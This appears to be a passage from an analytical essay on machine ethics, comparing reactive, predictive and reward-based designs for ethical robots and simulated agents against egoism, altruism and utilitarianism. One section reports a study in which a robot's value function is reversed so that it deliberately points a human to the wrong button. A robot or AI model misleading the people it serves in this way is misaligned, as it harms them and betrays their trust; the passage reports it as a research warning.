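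In the main example, a robot watches one agent hit another, and the victim cries out. The robot works out who caused the harm by following the movements. It treats the cry as a bad outcome and lowers the value it attaches to hitting, as if it had hit someone itself and got that reaction. It might also come to expect more violence from the attacker and step in sooner next time.

Balkenius and colleagues describe the robot's emotions with four quantities, from which they calculate an overall valence:

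valence = hope + relief − fear − frustration

After an event, the robot's valence is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. A robot that expected praise worth 0.6 and received praise worth 0.2 would have a valence of −0.4, which corresponds to frustration. In this model, shame is the expectation of social punishment and pride is the expectation of social reward. The same calculation can be used for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to prefer actions that have led to high reward.

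Seeing distress would change this robot's behaviour only because its designers had made signs of distress count as a bad outcome for the robot. If a cry had no effect on its values, the robot could recognise the cry perfectly and still learn nothing moral from it. Balkenius and colleagues did not build or simulate the robot, so it is uncertain whether the parts would work together. The robot would also be much more than a reactive agent, because two of the seven abilities they require are predicting the consequences of actions and inferring other agents' goals.

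Watching others can also teach the wrong lesson. Balkenius and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which children who had seen an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. The doll showed no pain, so the experiment does not directly contradict the proposal, but a robot could face the same situation whenever a victim hides its distress or is out of sight. They admit that the robot's morality would depend on the people it grew up among. They also doubt that a first version could learn a symbolic norm, such as not flying a flag upside down, where it is harder to see who is responsible or how people react.

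### When another's need counts as one's own

Experiments on homeostatic coupling test a simpler version of this idea. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as energy, within a healthy range. In the first version of the food-sharing experiment in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) rewarded an agent whenever its need fell. The agent could eat food or pass it to a partner that could do nothing for itself. Yoshida and Man modelled this choice on studies of capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh.

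If D is need and β is a constant, the reward is

reward = β × (D before − D after)

In the uncoupled conditions, D is the agent's own need. In the coupled conditions, it is the agent's need plus half of its partner's, so the reward becomes

reward = β × (fall in own need + 0.5 × fall in partner's need)

The coupled agent therefore earns half as much for relieving its partner as for giving itself equal relief. In the fuller 2025 paper by Yoshida and Man, need is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. An agent with high energy that passes food to its partner has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected need by about 0.29. Feeding a hungry partner lowers the coupled need by 0.5 × 2.95, or about 1.47, so passing is better over a single step. If both are hungry, eating lowers the coupled need by twice as much as passing, so the agent does better to eat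 first. This priority order resembles the Value Vessel's, but it comes from the weight of 0.5 and needs no switch.

Only the coupled agents learned to share, so seeing the partner's need was not enough. Coupled agents that could not see their partner's energy passed food often, apparently more than the partner needed. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

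The simulation also ended if the partner went hungry for ten steps in a row, but this gave a selfish agent that ate at every step no reason to help. The reward was for a fall in need, so an agent that stayed full earned nothing more and lost nothing when the simulation ended.

A later task came closer to giving agents a selfish reason to help. Two agents moved around a field, and an agent that had an accident couldn't move until the other fed it. Keeping a partner alive could therefore benefit an agent later, yet uncoupled agents still did not learn to help. This is limited evidence against learning to help out of self-interest, because the agents had almost nothing to gain from mutual aid within the period that mattered to their learning. Each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident per step, and the learning method discounted future reward by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps away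 counted for less than 1% of its value.

Both agents in the field used the same neural network, so they are comparable to clones. Similarity led to altruism in the evolved robots because selection copied a genome more often when its clones received food. The learning method used here, however, presumably credited each action with the later reward of the agent that took it, so a benefit to an identical partner counted only if the coupling added it to that reward.

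In the 2024 experiments, agents had direct access to their partner's energy. For the 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man also tested whether an agent could infer this energy from the partner's outward expression, a set of five numbers that changed with its energy. The agent learned how its own expression related to its own energy and applied the same relation to its partner. This worked because both agents had the same expression when they were in the same state. In a task where the agent had to carry food to the partner, uncoupled pairs lasted about 300 to 370 steps on average, whether or not the agent learned to read expressions. Coupled pairs in which the agent also had information about its partner's energy lasted 2,600 to 2,800 steps.

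Unexpectedly, coupled pairs still lasted more than 1,100 steps on average when the agent's way of reading expressions was random and untrained. Perhaps even a badly distorted reading changed when the partner ate, which would give the agent something to learn from. In Sanyal's smaller model, by contrast, agents did not help at all when the signal was incorrect. How accurate the signal must be may therefore depend on the task and on whether the agent can learn.

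Sanyal also tested whether coupling still leads to help when helping takes several steps. The agent started in the middle of a corridor, with food at one end and its partner at the other. Without coupling, it fetched the food and ate it, but with coupling it carried the food to its partner and handed it over at step 9 of 18. Coupling lowered the agent's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised its partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. When Sanyal made the agents use energy faster and changed how much they gained from food, no tested coupling strength produced help, even when the partner's shortage counted as much as the agent's own.

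Researchers disagree about how much such results show. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) takes Yoshida and Man's experiment as support for the idea that care can arise when the self that an agent maintains expands to include others. Sanyal makes no claim about empathy or altruism, but argues that coupling differs from a bonus for helping because the partner's shortage changes the agent's internal state before it plans. That is a fair description of his controller. But in both models, the designer has made the partner's need count against the agent, so it is not surprising that the agent acts to reduce it.

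Other designers explicitly include concern for others in the reward. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), each learning agent receives its own reward plus the rewards of others, weighted by their genetic similarity, h. If helping lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises another's by b, the helper's total reward changes by hb − c, so helping increases its total when hb > c. This condition is Hamilton's rule, and here it follows from the definition of the reward, whereas Waibel and colleagues' robots evolved to fit the rule without such a term. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the rule to design the decisions of autonomous systems. It replaces genetic relatedness with a measure based on the agents' tasks and goals, which leaves the designer to decide how much one agent's work should matter to another.

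## Reactive rules compared with agents that predict consequences

The Vessels do not predict the results of their actions. Other researchers have built robots and simulated agents that predict the results of several possible actions and choose one on that basis, but these agents need a model of their surroundings and enough time to use it.

### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and his colleagues gave a robot an internal simulator that they called a consequence engine. Winfield's 2014 Robohub article, *Experiments designing an ethical robot*, illustrates it with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on or turn right.

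The robot first simulates each action, including how the human would move. It then scores how safe the robot and the human would be afterwards. Finally, it applies a fixed rule. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human. Headleand describes the four outcomes as follows:

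| Robot's action | Outcome for the robot | Outcome for the human |
|---|---|---|
| stand still | safe | falls in |
| turn left | safe | falls in |
| go straight on | falls in | falls in |
| turn right | slight collision | slight collision |

The human's outcome depends on the robot's action, so the second part of the rule applies and the robot turns right. Without the human, the robot would avoid the hole.

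Winfield's team tested this with a second robot in place of the human. The team gave the first robot the location of the hole, which was a square marked on a robot-football pitch. The second robot could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The first robot left its route and drove into the second robot's path, triggering its collision avoidance and turning it away. The first robot then continued to its own goal. This worked in every run, but it relied on the second robot turning away as programmed, whereas a real person might step around the first robot and keep walking.

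### Two people and one robot

The team then added a third robot, so that two "humans" headed for the hole at about the same time. They gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write that rule. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

Headleand's thesis reports that the robot rescued a human in 58% of runs. This agrees with the original figures, in which the robot saved at least one human in 19 of 33 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 73%. Across all runs, the robot saved only 22 of 66 humans, or a third.

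Headleand attributes the failures to the symmetry of the experiment, which left the robot unable to decide whom to rescue. In Winfield's videos, the robot started towards one human, detected the other, changed course and lost the time it needed to reach either. Winfield says there was clearly time to rescue one. A robot that chose one at random and kept to that choice would therefore probably have saved someone in nearly every run.

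So the predictions were probably good enough, but the robot did not stick to its decisions. It apparently compared its options afresh each time, without giving weight to the rescue it had already begun. A reactive agent can have similar trouble. A type 3a vehicle with equally bright lamps on its left and right gets equal readings from both sensors and at first drives straight between them.

### The Ethical Layer

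In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the consequence engine into an "Ethical Layer", a separate part of the program that checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. They tested it on two small humanoid robots, one of which again stood in for a human.

The robot guesses where the human is going from the direction of its gaze. It then considers up to five places to go itself. Two are marked locations, one of them dangerous, and the other three lie along the human's predicted path. For each option, the layer extends both paths and works out where the robot and the human would end up. It scores the safety of each as

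safety = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance from the danger in metres. The score is 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre.

In this layer, a human counts as safe enough above a score of 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 centimetres. If an action keeps the human above that score, the action's value depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot would be obeying any order it has been given. Otherwise, the value depends only on the human's safety. Vanderelst and Winfield designed this rule to reproduce the ranking of Asimov's laws.

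In four experiments, the robot behaved as intended. It avoided a dangerous place when it had no orders, and went there when the human told it to. When the human walked towards the danger, the robot blocked the way, although this brought the robot closer to the danger. It also delayed obeying an order until it had stopped the human.

To prevent needless changes of course, the layer intervenes only if the best option's value is at least 0.2 higher than the next best. If two rescues were equally good, the layer might not order either, because their values would be the same. The experiments did not test this, because they included only one human.

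### Changing whose outcome counts

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a version of the same layer to show how easily a helpful robot becomes harmful. In their game, a robot and a "human" (again a second robot) could each win by moving onto the correct button out of two. Only the robot knew which button was correct. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button, and its program assumed the human would follow its advice.

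The program scored each agent by how far it would end up from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that turned these scores into the value of an action:

| Value of an action | Human heads for the wrong button | Human heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|
| human's score | robot points to the right button | robot does not interfere |
| robot's own score | robot goes to the right button | robot goes to the right button |
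| minus the human's score | robot does nothing | robot points to the wrong button |

They call the three versions ethical, competitive (or egoistic) and aggressive. "Competitive" is slightly misleading, because whether the human wins has no effect on that robot's choice.

They conclude that building ethical robots inevitably makes unethical ones easier to build. A robot could be required to check its rules with a secure server. They doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and they call for legislation.

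A Vessel's behaviour is just as easy to reverse. If red light slowed its motors instead of speeding them up, it would tend to stop beside a suffering neighbour and might block its way to the lamp. That is about the worst it could do, whereas the aggressive robot can mislead the human because its program predicts how the human will respond to advice. Prediction makes a robot more useful or more dangerous, depending on how well it scores the outcomes it predicts.

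### Bentham's utilitarianism as an algorithm

Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell introduced in 1996, is a simulated society on a grid that wraps at the edges. Its agents gather sugar and spice, consume some of each at every step and starve if they run out. They can also trade, lend, have children, catch diseases and kill one another for resources. By default, an agent goes wherever it can collect the most.

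Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, replaced this default with explicit ethical theories. They started from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that one could measure the happiness an action produces by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, among other things. Their equation for one agent's happiness is

h = c × p × [e(i + d) + 0.5 × F]

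Here c is certainty, p is nearness in time, e is extent (for Bentham, the number of people affected), i is intensity and d is duration. F is an estimate of later rewards, based on the future values of e, i and d. These rewards count for half because they are less certain. In the simulation, happiness means gains of sugar and spice, which is much narrower than what Bentham had in mind.

An agent calculates h for itself and for each nearby agent that a move would affect. It then chooses the move with the highest utility:

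utility = s × own happiness + (1 − s) × total happiness of the others

The selfishness factor, s, is 1 for an egoist, 0 for an altruist and 0.5 for a utilitarian, who counts everyone equally. Suppose a rich cell would give an agent 6 units of happiness but reduce its two neighbours' happiness by 3 and 4 units, while a poor cell would give it 1 unit without affecting them. The rich cell's utility is 6s − 7(1 − s) = 13s − 7, and the poor cell's is s. The agent takes the rich cell only if s is above 7/12, or about 0.58, so an egoist would take the rich cell and a utilitarian or an altruist would take the poor one.

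### How much selfishness a society can survive

In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (2024), Kremer-Herman and Gupta tested values of s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Every agent in a society had the same value. Each society began with 250 agents and ran for 5,000 steps, and no agent lived longer than 100 steps. They used 100 starting arrangements for each value, for a total of 10,100 runs.

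| Selfishness factor | Societies that died out |
|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 67% |
| 0.01–0.05 | 1.0% |
| 0.06–0.49 | 1.0–1.8% |
| 0.50 (utilitarian) | 0% |
| 0.51–0.80 | 1.0–1.8% |
| 0.81–0.85 | 5.2% |
| 0.86–0.90 | 21.0% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 56.0% |
| 0.96–0.99 | 66.7% |
| 1 (egoist) | 62% |

Nearly all the other societies ended with more agents than they started with. Kremer-Herman and Gupta conclude that societies do well when they are 10% to 80% greedy, and that wholly selfish and wholly selfless ones usually collapse. The lower limit could be 1%. The evidence that exactly 50% is best is weak. If the true extinction rate at 50% were 1.2%, as at many neighbouring values, 100 independent runs would have about a 30% chance of producing no extinctions.

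Egoist societies collapse mainly because agents kill one another and strip the richest areas. Kremer-Herman and Gupta say that altruist societies collapse because agents give up what they need whenever a neighbour objects, and that a little self-interest is enough to overcome minor objections. The formula makes the second claim doubtful, because at s = 0.01 an agent's own happiness has only 1/99 of the weight of a neighbour's, so even a small objection would usually outweigh it.

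Ties between moves may be a better explanation. If none of an altruist's moves affects anyone else, they all have a utility of 0, and the altruist has no reason to prefer food to starvation. With s = 0.01, the agent takes the food whenever nobody else is affected. One could check this by keeping s at 0 but letting altruists choose the richest cell when moves are tied. If most of these societies survived, the altruists' problem would be indifference when helping themselves harms nobody.

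The upper limit also depends on everyone being equally selfish. Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed egoists with utilitarians and found that societies starting with at least 40% utilitarians ended larger than they began more than half the time. At 60% utilitarians, this rose to about three quarters. A society of 40% utilitarians and 60% egoists has an average selfishness of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. When every agent had a selfishness of about 0.8, roughly 99% of societies grew. Complete egoists therefore seem to do much more damage than the same average selfishness spread evenly across agents, at least when they start as the majority.

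### Selfishness that changes with need

In *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), Kremer-Herman and Jiang let agents adjust their selfishness, s. At each step, an agent works out how long it could survive on its current stores. If this time has fallen since the previous step, s rises by 0.01; otherwise, it falls by 0.01. The researchers ran each version from 200 starting arrangements.

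| Starting selfishness | Died out with s fixed | Died out with s changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 83 of 200 | 61 of 200 |
| 0.5 (utilitarian) | 0 of 200 | 13 of 200 |
| 1 (egoist) | 89 of 200 | 26 of 200 |

Kremer-Herman and Jiang say that the fixed versions reproduce the earlier results. Utilitarians again ranked above the other two, but most altruist and egoist societies now survived, with extinction rates of 41.5% and 44.5%, compared with 67% and 62% before. These differences are too large to be due to chance and may come from a later release of the software. The claim that wholly selfish and wholly selfless societies mostly collapse therefore holds for the 2024 experiments but not for these.

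This Sugarscape rule resembles Headleand's value trigger, but it responds to whether an agent's position is getting worse, while the trigger responds to a Vessel's current welfare. A rich agent with shrinking stores becomes more selfish, and a starving one that has just found a little food becomes less so. The Sugarscape rule is also slow, since an altruist needs at least 50 steps, half of the longest possible life, to reach a selfishness of 0.5.

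Kremer-Herman and Jiang attribute the altruists' modest improvement to this slowness, since average selfishness rose to only about 5% in the dangerous early period. Yet in the 2024 experiments, societies with a fixed selfishness of 1% to 5% almost never died out. Many agents may still have been at exactly 0 despite the 5% average.

### Agreement with the Vessels

In both sets of experiments, utilitarians did better than egoists and altruists, and altruists did better once they could become more selfish in times of need. That improvement was much larger for the Vessels than in Sugarscape. Egoists clearly outlived altruists among the Vessels but did about as badly as them in Sugarscape.

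The survival figures can't be compared. A Sugarscape society dies out only when its last agent dies, and succeeds only if it ends with more agents than it started with. Vessels do not reproduce, so even the Value Vessels would have failed to meet that standard for success. But the Altruism Vessels, with an average of 4.9 survivors, would often have avoided extinction.

The causes of death also differ because the two environments allow different selfish actions. Both kinds of agent nominally follow egoism, but an Egoism Vessel can harm others only by getting in their way, while a Sugarscape egoist can kill them and take what they own.

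### Does reactive control avoid the frame problem?

Headleand argues that reactive control could avoid the frame problem, because a reactive agent predicts nothing. He is right in the sense that a Vessel never has to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, since it responds only to light, bumps and the colour of its neighbours' lamps.

But Headleand had already decided which facts were relevant. He also relied on the fact that, in his arena, a red light usually meant that a neighbour needed to charge, and driving forwards from the lamp was a safe way to make room.

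Suppose there is a hole right beside the lamp. A Value Vessel coming from the opposite side stops to charge at the lamp, just short of the hole. When a neighbour's light turns red, the Vessel drives forwards over the lamp and falls in. The wiring that saved lives in the original arena now kills the Vessels that give way, while an Egoism Vessel parked in the same place stays safe. The Value Vessel has no sensor for holes, so it cannot detect the change.

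A hole sensor would fix this case but not every case. If one Vessel's solar cells break, for example, its light turns red, and charged neighbours keep moving away from the lamp to make room for it, even though it can't recharge. They already detect its distress, but their wiring produces the same response whatever the cause.

The predictive systems depend on their designers too. Winfield's team gave the robot the hole's location, and it would not have avoided a second hole that it had no information about. The Ethical Layer assumes that people walk in straight lines and stop within half a metre of the robot. Sugarscape agents consider only nearby cells and neighbours, and their designers set how much weight they give to the future. All these programs deal with so few facts and actions that the frame problem hardly arises for them either.

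The approaches differ more in what it takes to correct an omission. If the designers add a new hole to the consequence engine's model, the existing rule can use it to protect both the robot and the human. A Vessel needs a new sensor and new wiring, and its designer has to decide how strongly the new signal should act against the existing ones. Reactive control therefore avoids the frame problem only in a largely stable environment that the designer understands well. It may be enough for a machine with one job in one place, but it is a poor basis for a general account of ethical action, because new situations keep making new facts relevant.

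### Speed, predictability and justification

Reactive control is faster because a sensor reading changes the wheel speeds directly. The Ethical Layer ran about once a second, which was fast enough for a "human" that moved 3 centimetres in that time. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover almost half of the 3-metre arena between runs.

An agent that predicts consequences takes much longer to decide when it looks further ahead. With five possible actions at each step, there are 5 sequences of one step and 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of six. If each sequence took a thousandth of a second to simulate, simulating them all would take about 16 seconds. Vanderelst and Winfield recommend considering only a few options to keep the robot responsive, and cite evidence that people consider no more than two or three strategies at once. But considering fewer options makes it easier to leave out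 the best action.

A single Vessel's next movement is easier to predict than a choice that depends on a long simulation, because it follows from the Vessel's wiring and sensor readings. The behaviour of a group is hard to predict under either approach. The Hedonism Vessels formed an inner circle that Headleand had not designed, and Winfield's robot dithered although his team had not programmed it to. Even an explicit rule such as Sugarscape's can have effects that its designers discover only by running the simulation.

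The Ethical Layer has the practical advantage of being separate from the rest of the controller, so engineers can test it on its own and try to prove mathematically which actions it will allow. Such a proof would apply to the robot's decisions given its model of the world, but would not show that the model was accurate.

Agents that predict consequences have a clearer advantage when a decision must be justified. If an investigator asked why a robot left its route, a consequence engine could supply a record of the options, their predicted results and their scores. This would show that the robot moved because the human would otherwise have fallen into the hole. A Vessel's record would show only that red light had reached a sensor. The designer could add that moving usually makes room for others, but that reason played no part in the Vessel's action. Headleand himself reports that the machine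 ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson argue that only explicit ethical principles would let a machine justify its decisions afterwards.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues argue similarly for explicit algorithms, because outsiders can check them against the theory they are supposed to follow. They think developers should have to disclose the decision rules of their AI systems and the moral assumptions behind those rules. They admit that they implemented the ethical theories at a layperson's level, and publishing the code lets philosophers correct the implementations.

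Even a complete record does not show that an action was right. The aggressive robot's record could be as detailed as the helpful robot's, with accurate predictions and a correctly calculated score. An investigator could see that the program subtracts the human's score, but would need an ethical argument from outside the program to explain why that is wrong.

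## How the behaviour compares with egoism, altruism and utilitarianism as theories

Since a Vessel contains no statement of a theory that one could check, Headleand looked at its behaviour instead. He asked whether the behaviour had face validity, which means that it looks right on inspection, as a match for a one-line specification:

- An egoist pursues its own interest.
- A hedonist seeks as much pleasure and as little pain as possible.
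- A utilitarian works for "a greater good".
- An altruist does what is best for others.

Headleand concluded that, on a very simple level, all four Vessels conformed to their specifications. But specifications this short are easy to meet. The Hedonism Vessel would also pass as an egoist, and Headleand describes it as still essentially one. The phrase "a greater good" doesn't specify whose good counts or how to add it up. A more demanding test is to compare each Vessel's behaviour with what a competent follower of the theory, as philosophers state it, would do in its place.

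### Egoism over a whole life

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), ethical egoism is the claim that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximises my self-interest. Rational egoism is the same claim about what I have reason to do. A rational egoist cares only about how large a benefit is, not when it comes, and so gives up a small gain now for a larger one later, for example by paying into a pension. Ethical egoism also requires maximising self-interest, so it presumably has the same implication.

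The Egoism Vessel often fails this standard. Suppose it has enough charge for another 300 ticks but is stuck behind a wall of parked Vessels, and a lamp with free places is 100 ticks away. An egoist would leave for that lamp, but the Vessel stays where it is until its battery is empty.

The Vessel cannot detect the other lamp because its light sensors reach only 5 patches, but an egoist can also act on probabilities. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses a form of rational egoism that he calls the self-interest theory. Under risk, it recommends the act with the greatest expected benefit, which is the sum of each possible benefit or cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose survival is worth 1, a place at the full lamp has a 10% chance of opening in time, and a search has a 40% chance of finding another lamp. Waiting is then worth 0.1 and searching 0.4, so the theory recommends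 searching, whereas the Vessel waits whatever the chances are.

The deaths of Egoism Vessels in head-on jams or behind full lamps do not count against egoism as a theory. Parfit gives the example of someone who steals whenever he believes that he will not be caught, but is often wrong, which is a fault in the thief rather than in the theory.

An Egoism Vessel that already has a place matches the theory better. It stays put while a neighbour dies, which egoism probably recommends in this arena. In ordinary life, an egoist has reasons to be considerate, because people may refuse to cooperate with someone who breaks promises, or may attack him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument works only when the others are able to cooperate or retaliate. The arena removes most of these reasons, because no Vessel remembers who made room for it, and so an Egoism Vessel gains nothing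 by making room.

Some egoists would still give way. Parfit notes that a purely self-interested person need not be selfish, since the happiness of family and friends can be part of what makes his own life go well. *Egoism and altruism* (Kraut, 1998) describes an ancient form of egoism in which a person's good consists largely or exclusively in acting virtuously. Headleand's welfare value rules out both possibilities because it depends only on charge, collisions and closeness to the lamp.

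### Hedonism as a theory of value

Philosophers often use "hedonism" for a theory of what is good for someone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, it identifies self-interest with pleasure. It doesn't specify whose pleasure one ought to promote. A hedonistic egoist promotes his own, while Bentham, who had the same view of what is good, wanted to promote everyone's.

The Hedonism Vessel resembles the hedonistic egoist because nothing in its wiring responds to the pleasure of others. Headleand's definition of hedonism, an obligation to maximise one's net pleasure, also describes hedonistic egoism.

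However, this makes it hard to say how the Hedonism Vessel differs in theory from the Egoism Vessel. Headleand gave both the same welfare value and described it as a scale from pain to pleasure. If a Vessel's self-interest consists only of pleasure, then egoism and hedonistic egoism require the same conduct, and the Egoism Vessel should also move away from blows. The bump reflexes make a Vessel better at serving its interests without changing what those interests are.

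The two theories differ only if something other than pleasure can be good for an agent. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. This is worse for her if only pleasure matters, but it may be better for her if her interests consist in fulfilling her desires. No Vessel has an interest like Kate's, so the experiment could not have distinguished the two theories, however well Headleand had wired the Vessels.

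The reflexes are a reasonable rule of thumb for maximising pleasure. Suppose again that light reaches full strength 1 patch from the lamp and that charging stops at 5 patches. Each patch of distance then lowers welfare by 0.5/4 = 0.125, while a collision lowers it by 0.5. Backing away by one patch therefore increases total welfare unless the Vessel takes more than four times as long to return as the collision would have lasted. But the Vessel backs away the same way even when this takes it out of charging range. It also ignores its own hunger, looking for a lamp the same way at 10% charge as at 90%. A hedonistic egoist would take all its pleasures and pains into account, including future ones.

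### The utilitarian sum

Utilitarians usually add up everyone's welfare and weight each person equally. The Utilitarian Vessel instead uses an average in which its own weight is 1 and the weight of a neighbour 4 patches away, at four-fifths of the sensor's range, is only 0.2.

This weighting can change whether a Vessel stays or leaves. Suppose a Vessel beside a lamp has a welfare of 0.4 and two neighbours 4 patches away, each with a welfare of −0.3. Its weighted total is 0.4 − 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.28. Dividing by the total weight of 1.4 gives an empathy value of 0.2, so the Vessel stays, assuming as before that it leaves only at negative values. With equal weights, the total would be 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the Vessel would leave.

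Adding up present welfare with equal weights would still not be utilitarian, because utilitarianism compares the results of the available actions. Suppose a Vessel has a full battery in full-strength light, so its welfare is 1, and a neighbour outside charging range has 10% charge and a welfare of −0.4. The total is 0.6, and the Vessel stays under either weighting. If it stays, the neighbour's welfare falls to −0.5 when its battery runs out, and the total becomes 0.5. If it leaves and the two exchange places, then by the time the first Vessel has used 20% of its charge and the second has gained 30%, their welfare values are 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7. A utilitarian would therefore leave, even though the present total is positive.

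Another problem with averaging is that a Vessel can raise the average it senses by driving away from suffering neighbours, which does nothing for them. The Vessel does not aim to do this, but its wiring keeps it moving near distressed neighbours and lets it settle near contented ones, so it may end up where an agent with that aim would.

Headleand acknowledges that the weights give the Vessel some preference for its own needs. He says this helps to explain its success, since it typically sacrifices itself only in extreme circumstances. A utilitarian could defend the preference on the same grounds. Parfit argues that consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, can recommend motives other than always trying to produce the best outcome. If everyone constantly tried to do so, the outcome might be worse than if they had, for instance, strong attachments to particular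 people. A utilitarian designer might therefore build Vessels that favour themselves, if this raised overall welfare.

On this defence, the Utilitarian Vessel need not make utilitarian decisions, but it should be the design a utilitarian would choose to build. If survival is a fair guide to welfare, though, a utilitarian designer should prefer the Value Vessel, which had better survival counts in every setting.

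### Who gained from the sacrifices?

Headleand's account of altruism covers behavioural altruism first, then ethical altruism. Behavioural altruism requires an act to leave the agent worse off and to benefit others, and a Vessel can meet one of these conditions without the other.

The Altruism Vessel clearly gives up a chance to charge when it leaves a lamp. Whether anyone benefits depends on what would have happened if it had stayed. The needy neighbour may take the free place and live longer, or another Vessel may get there first. Headleand's traces show where the Vessels went but not how much charge others gained from each departure. One could measure the benefit by saving the simulation just before a Vessel leaves, running it twice from that moment, once with the Vessel's empathy sensor on and once with it off, and comparing the others' survival.

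The Hedonism Vessel, by contrast, is useful to others without being altruistic. When it moves forward after a push, it lets the Vessel behind it into the light and loses little or nothing itself.

The Altruism Vessel also falls short of Headleand's one-line specification, that an altruist does what is best for others. When several of these Vessels leave to make room for one sufferer that needs a single place, every departure after the first may be useless. An ethical altruist disregards its own interests, so it might see no reason to avoid a useless sacrifice unless the sacrifice harmed others later. A Vessel that leaves with little charge soon turns red and drives its neighbours away from the next lamp, and once its battery is empty, it cannot make room for anyone. An altruist that considered others' interests over the whole run would therefore keep itself reasonably well charged, but the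 Altruism Vessel responds only to others' immediate needs, just as the Egoism Vessel responds only to its own.

The Value Vessel most resembles common-sense morality, though it fits none of the four theories. Common-sense morality sometimes requires a sacrifice, particularly when the agent loses little and others gain much. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is getting one's shirtsleeve wet to save a drowning person. The value trigger roughly accounts for whether the Vessel is in good enough condition to make a sacrifice, but not for how much its neighbour would gain. If no other sufferer is in range, a Vessel in good condition leaves just as readily for a neighbour slightly below zero as for one about to die.

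### Survival as a measure

Headleand says he uses survival as a measure because the Vessels' ultimate purpose is to survive and because descriptions of ethical theories often mention sacrifice. He argues that the survival counts seem to support some egoists' criticism that altruism is destructive because it treats each person's life as something to give up for others.

The counts do not support the criticism in the sense that matters, because a theory about what people ought to do does not become false when its followers die. If a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, his death shows that his principle can require great sacrifice, which its defenders already accept. Whether the sacrifice is worth making is a moral question, which we cannot answer by counting deaths.

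The survival count is also not neutral between the theories, because it gives each survivor the same weight and adds them up, which is close to how a utilitarian would judge the result. Egoism does not rank outcomes this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, two people would each benefit from going to a hockey game, but only one seat is left. Ethical egoism recommends that each go. The egoist can reply to the charge of contradiction that the theory does not rank the two attendances together as a single outcome. Two Vessels heading for the last place at a lamp are in the same position. If each does the best it can for itself, the death of one is not a failure by egoism's standard.

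A fairer test would use a different measure for each theory. To test egoism, one could put a single selfish Vessel among 14 Vessels of another type and record how often it survives. To test altruism, one could replace the selfish Vessel with an altruist and record how many of the other 14 survive. The ranking might then change, because a selfish Vessel would probably do well among Vessels that give way, and a lone altruist might save others more effectively than a crowd of altruists that keep displacing one another.

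A hedonist should measure an agent's success by its welfare over time. Suppose one Vessel spends 9,000 ticks at a welfare of 1 and then dies, while another survives all 10,000 ticks with an average welfare of −0.4. The first has an accumulated welfare of 9,000 and the second −4,000, yet only the second counts as a success in Headleand's tables. The simulation already computed welfare to colour the valence lights, so he could have reported it alongside survival.

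### When bad results for everyone count against a theory

Survival counts may still matter because a theory can defeat its own aims when everyone follows it. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if all of us successfully follow it, the aims it gives each of us will be achieved less well than if none of us had. Adams (1989) explains in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* that self-defeat is direct when it results from actually doing what the theory recommends.

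Incompetence therefore does not make a theory directly self-defeating. If the bad effects come merely from having a certain disposition, the theory is only indirectly self-defeating. In Parfit's example, a man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and he offers a stranger a reward for driving him home. The man never does what will be worse for him, so he would not pay once he was home. He is also a hopeless liar, so the stranger knows this and leaves him there. He would have been better off if he were disposed to keep his promises even when doing so was worse for him. Parfit does not regard this as an objection to the self-interest theory, since the theory implies that the man should change his disposition if he can.

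Direct self-defeat can occur when a theory gives people different aims. Imagine two Vessels that each make one choice without influencing the other's. In the first situation, each can take 1 unit of charge or let the other have 2. In the second, each can take 2 units or let the other have 1. The table shows how much charge each Vessel receives when both follow the same theory.

| Choice | Pure egoists | Pure altruists | Utilitarians |
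|---|---|---|---|
| take 1 or give 2 | 1 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| take 2 or give 1 | 2 each | 1 each | 2 each |

The egoists face a Prisoner's Dilemma in the first situation. An egoist gets 1 more unit by taking, whatever the other does, but if both take, both end up with less than if both had given. The altruists face the reverse problem in the second situation. An altruist aims only to increase the other's charge, and giving adds 1 unit to it whatever the other does. But if both give, each ends up with 1 unit instead of 2.

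Utilitarians avoid both problems because they share one aim. Parfit shows that a theory giving everyone the same aims cannot be directly self-defeating. If people's acts together produce the best outcome, nobody could have improved it by acting differently, so everyone must have been following the theory.

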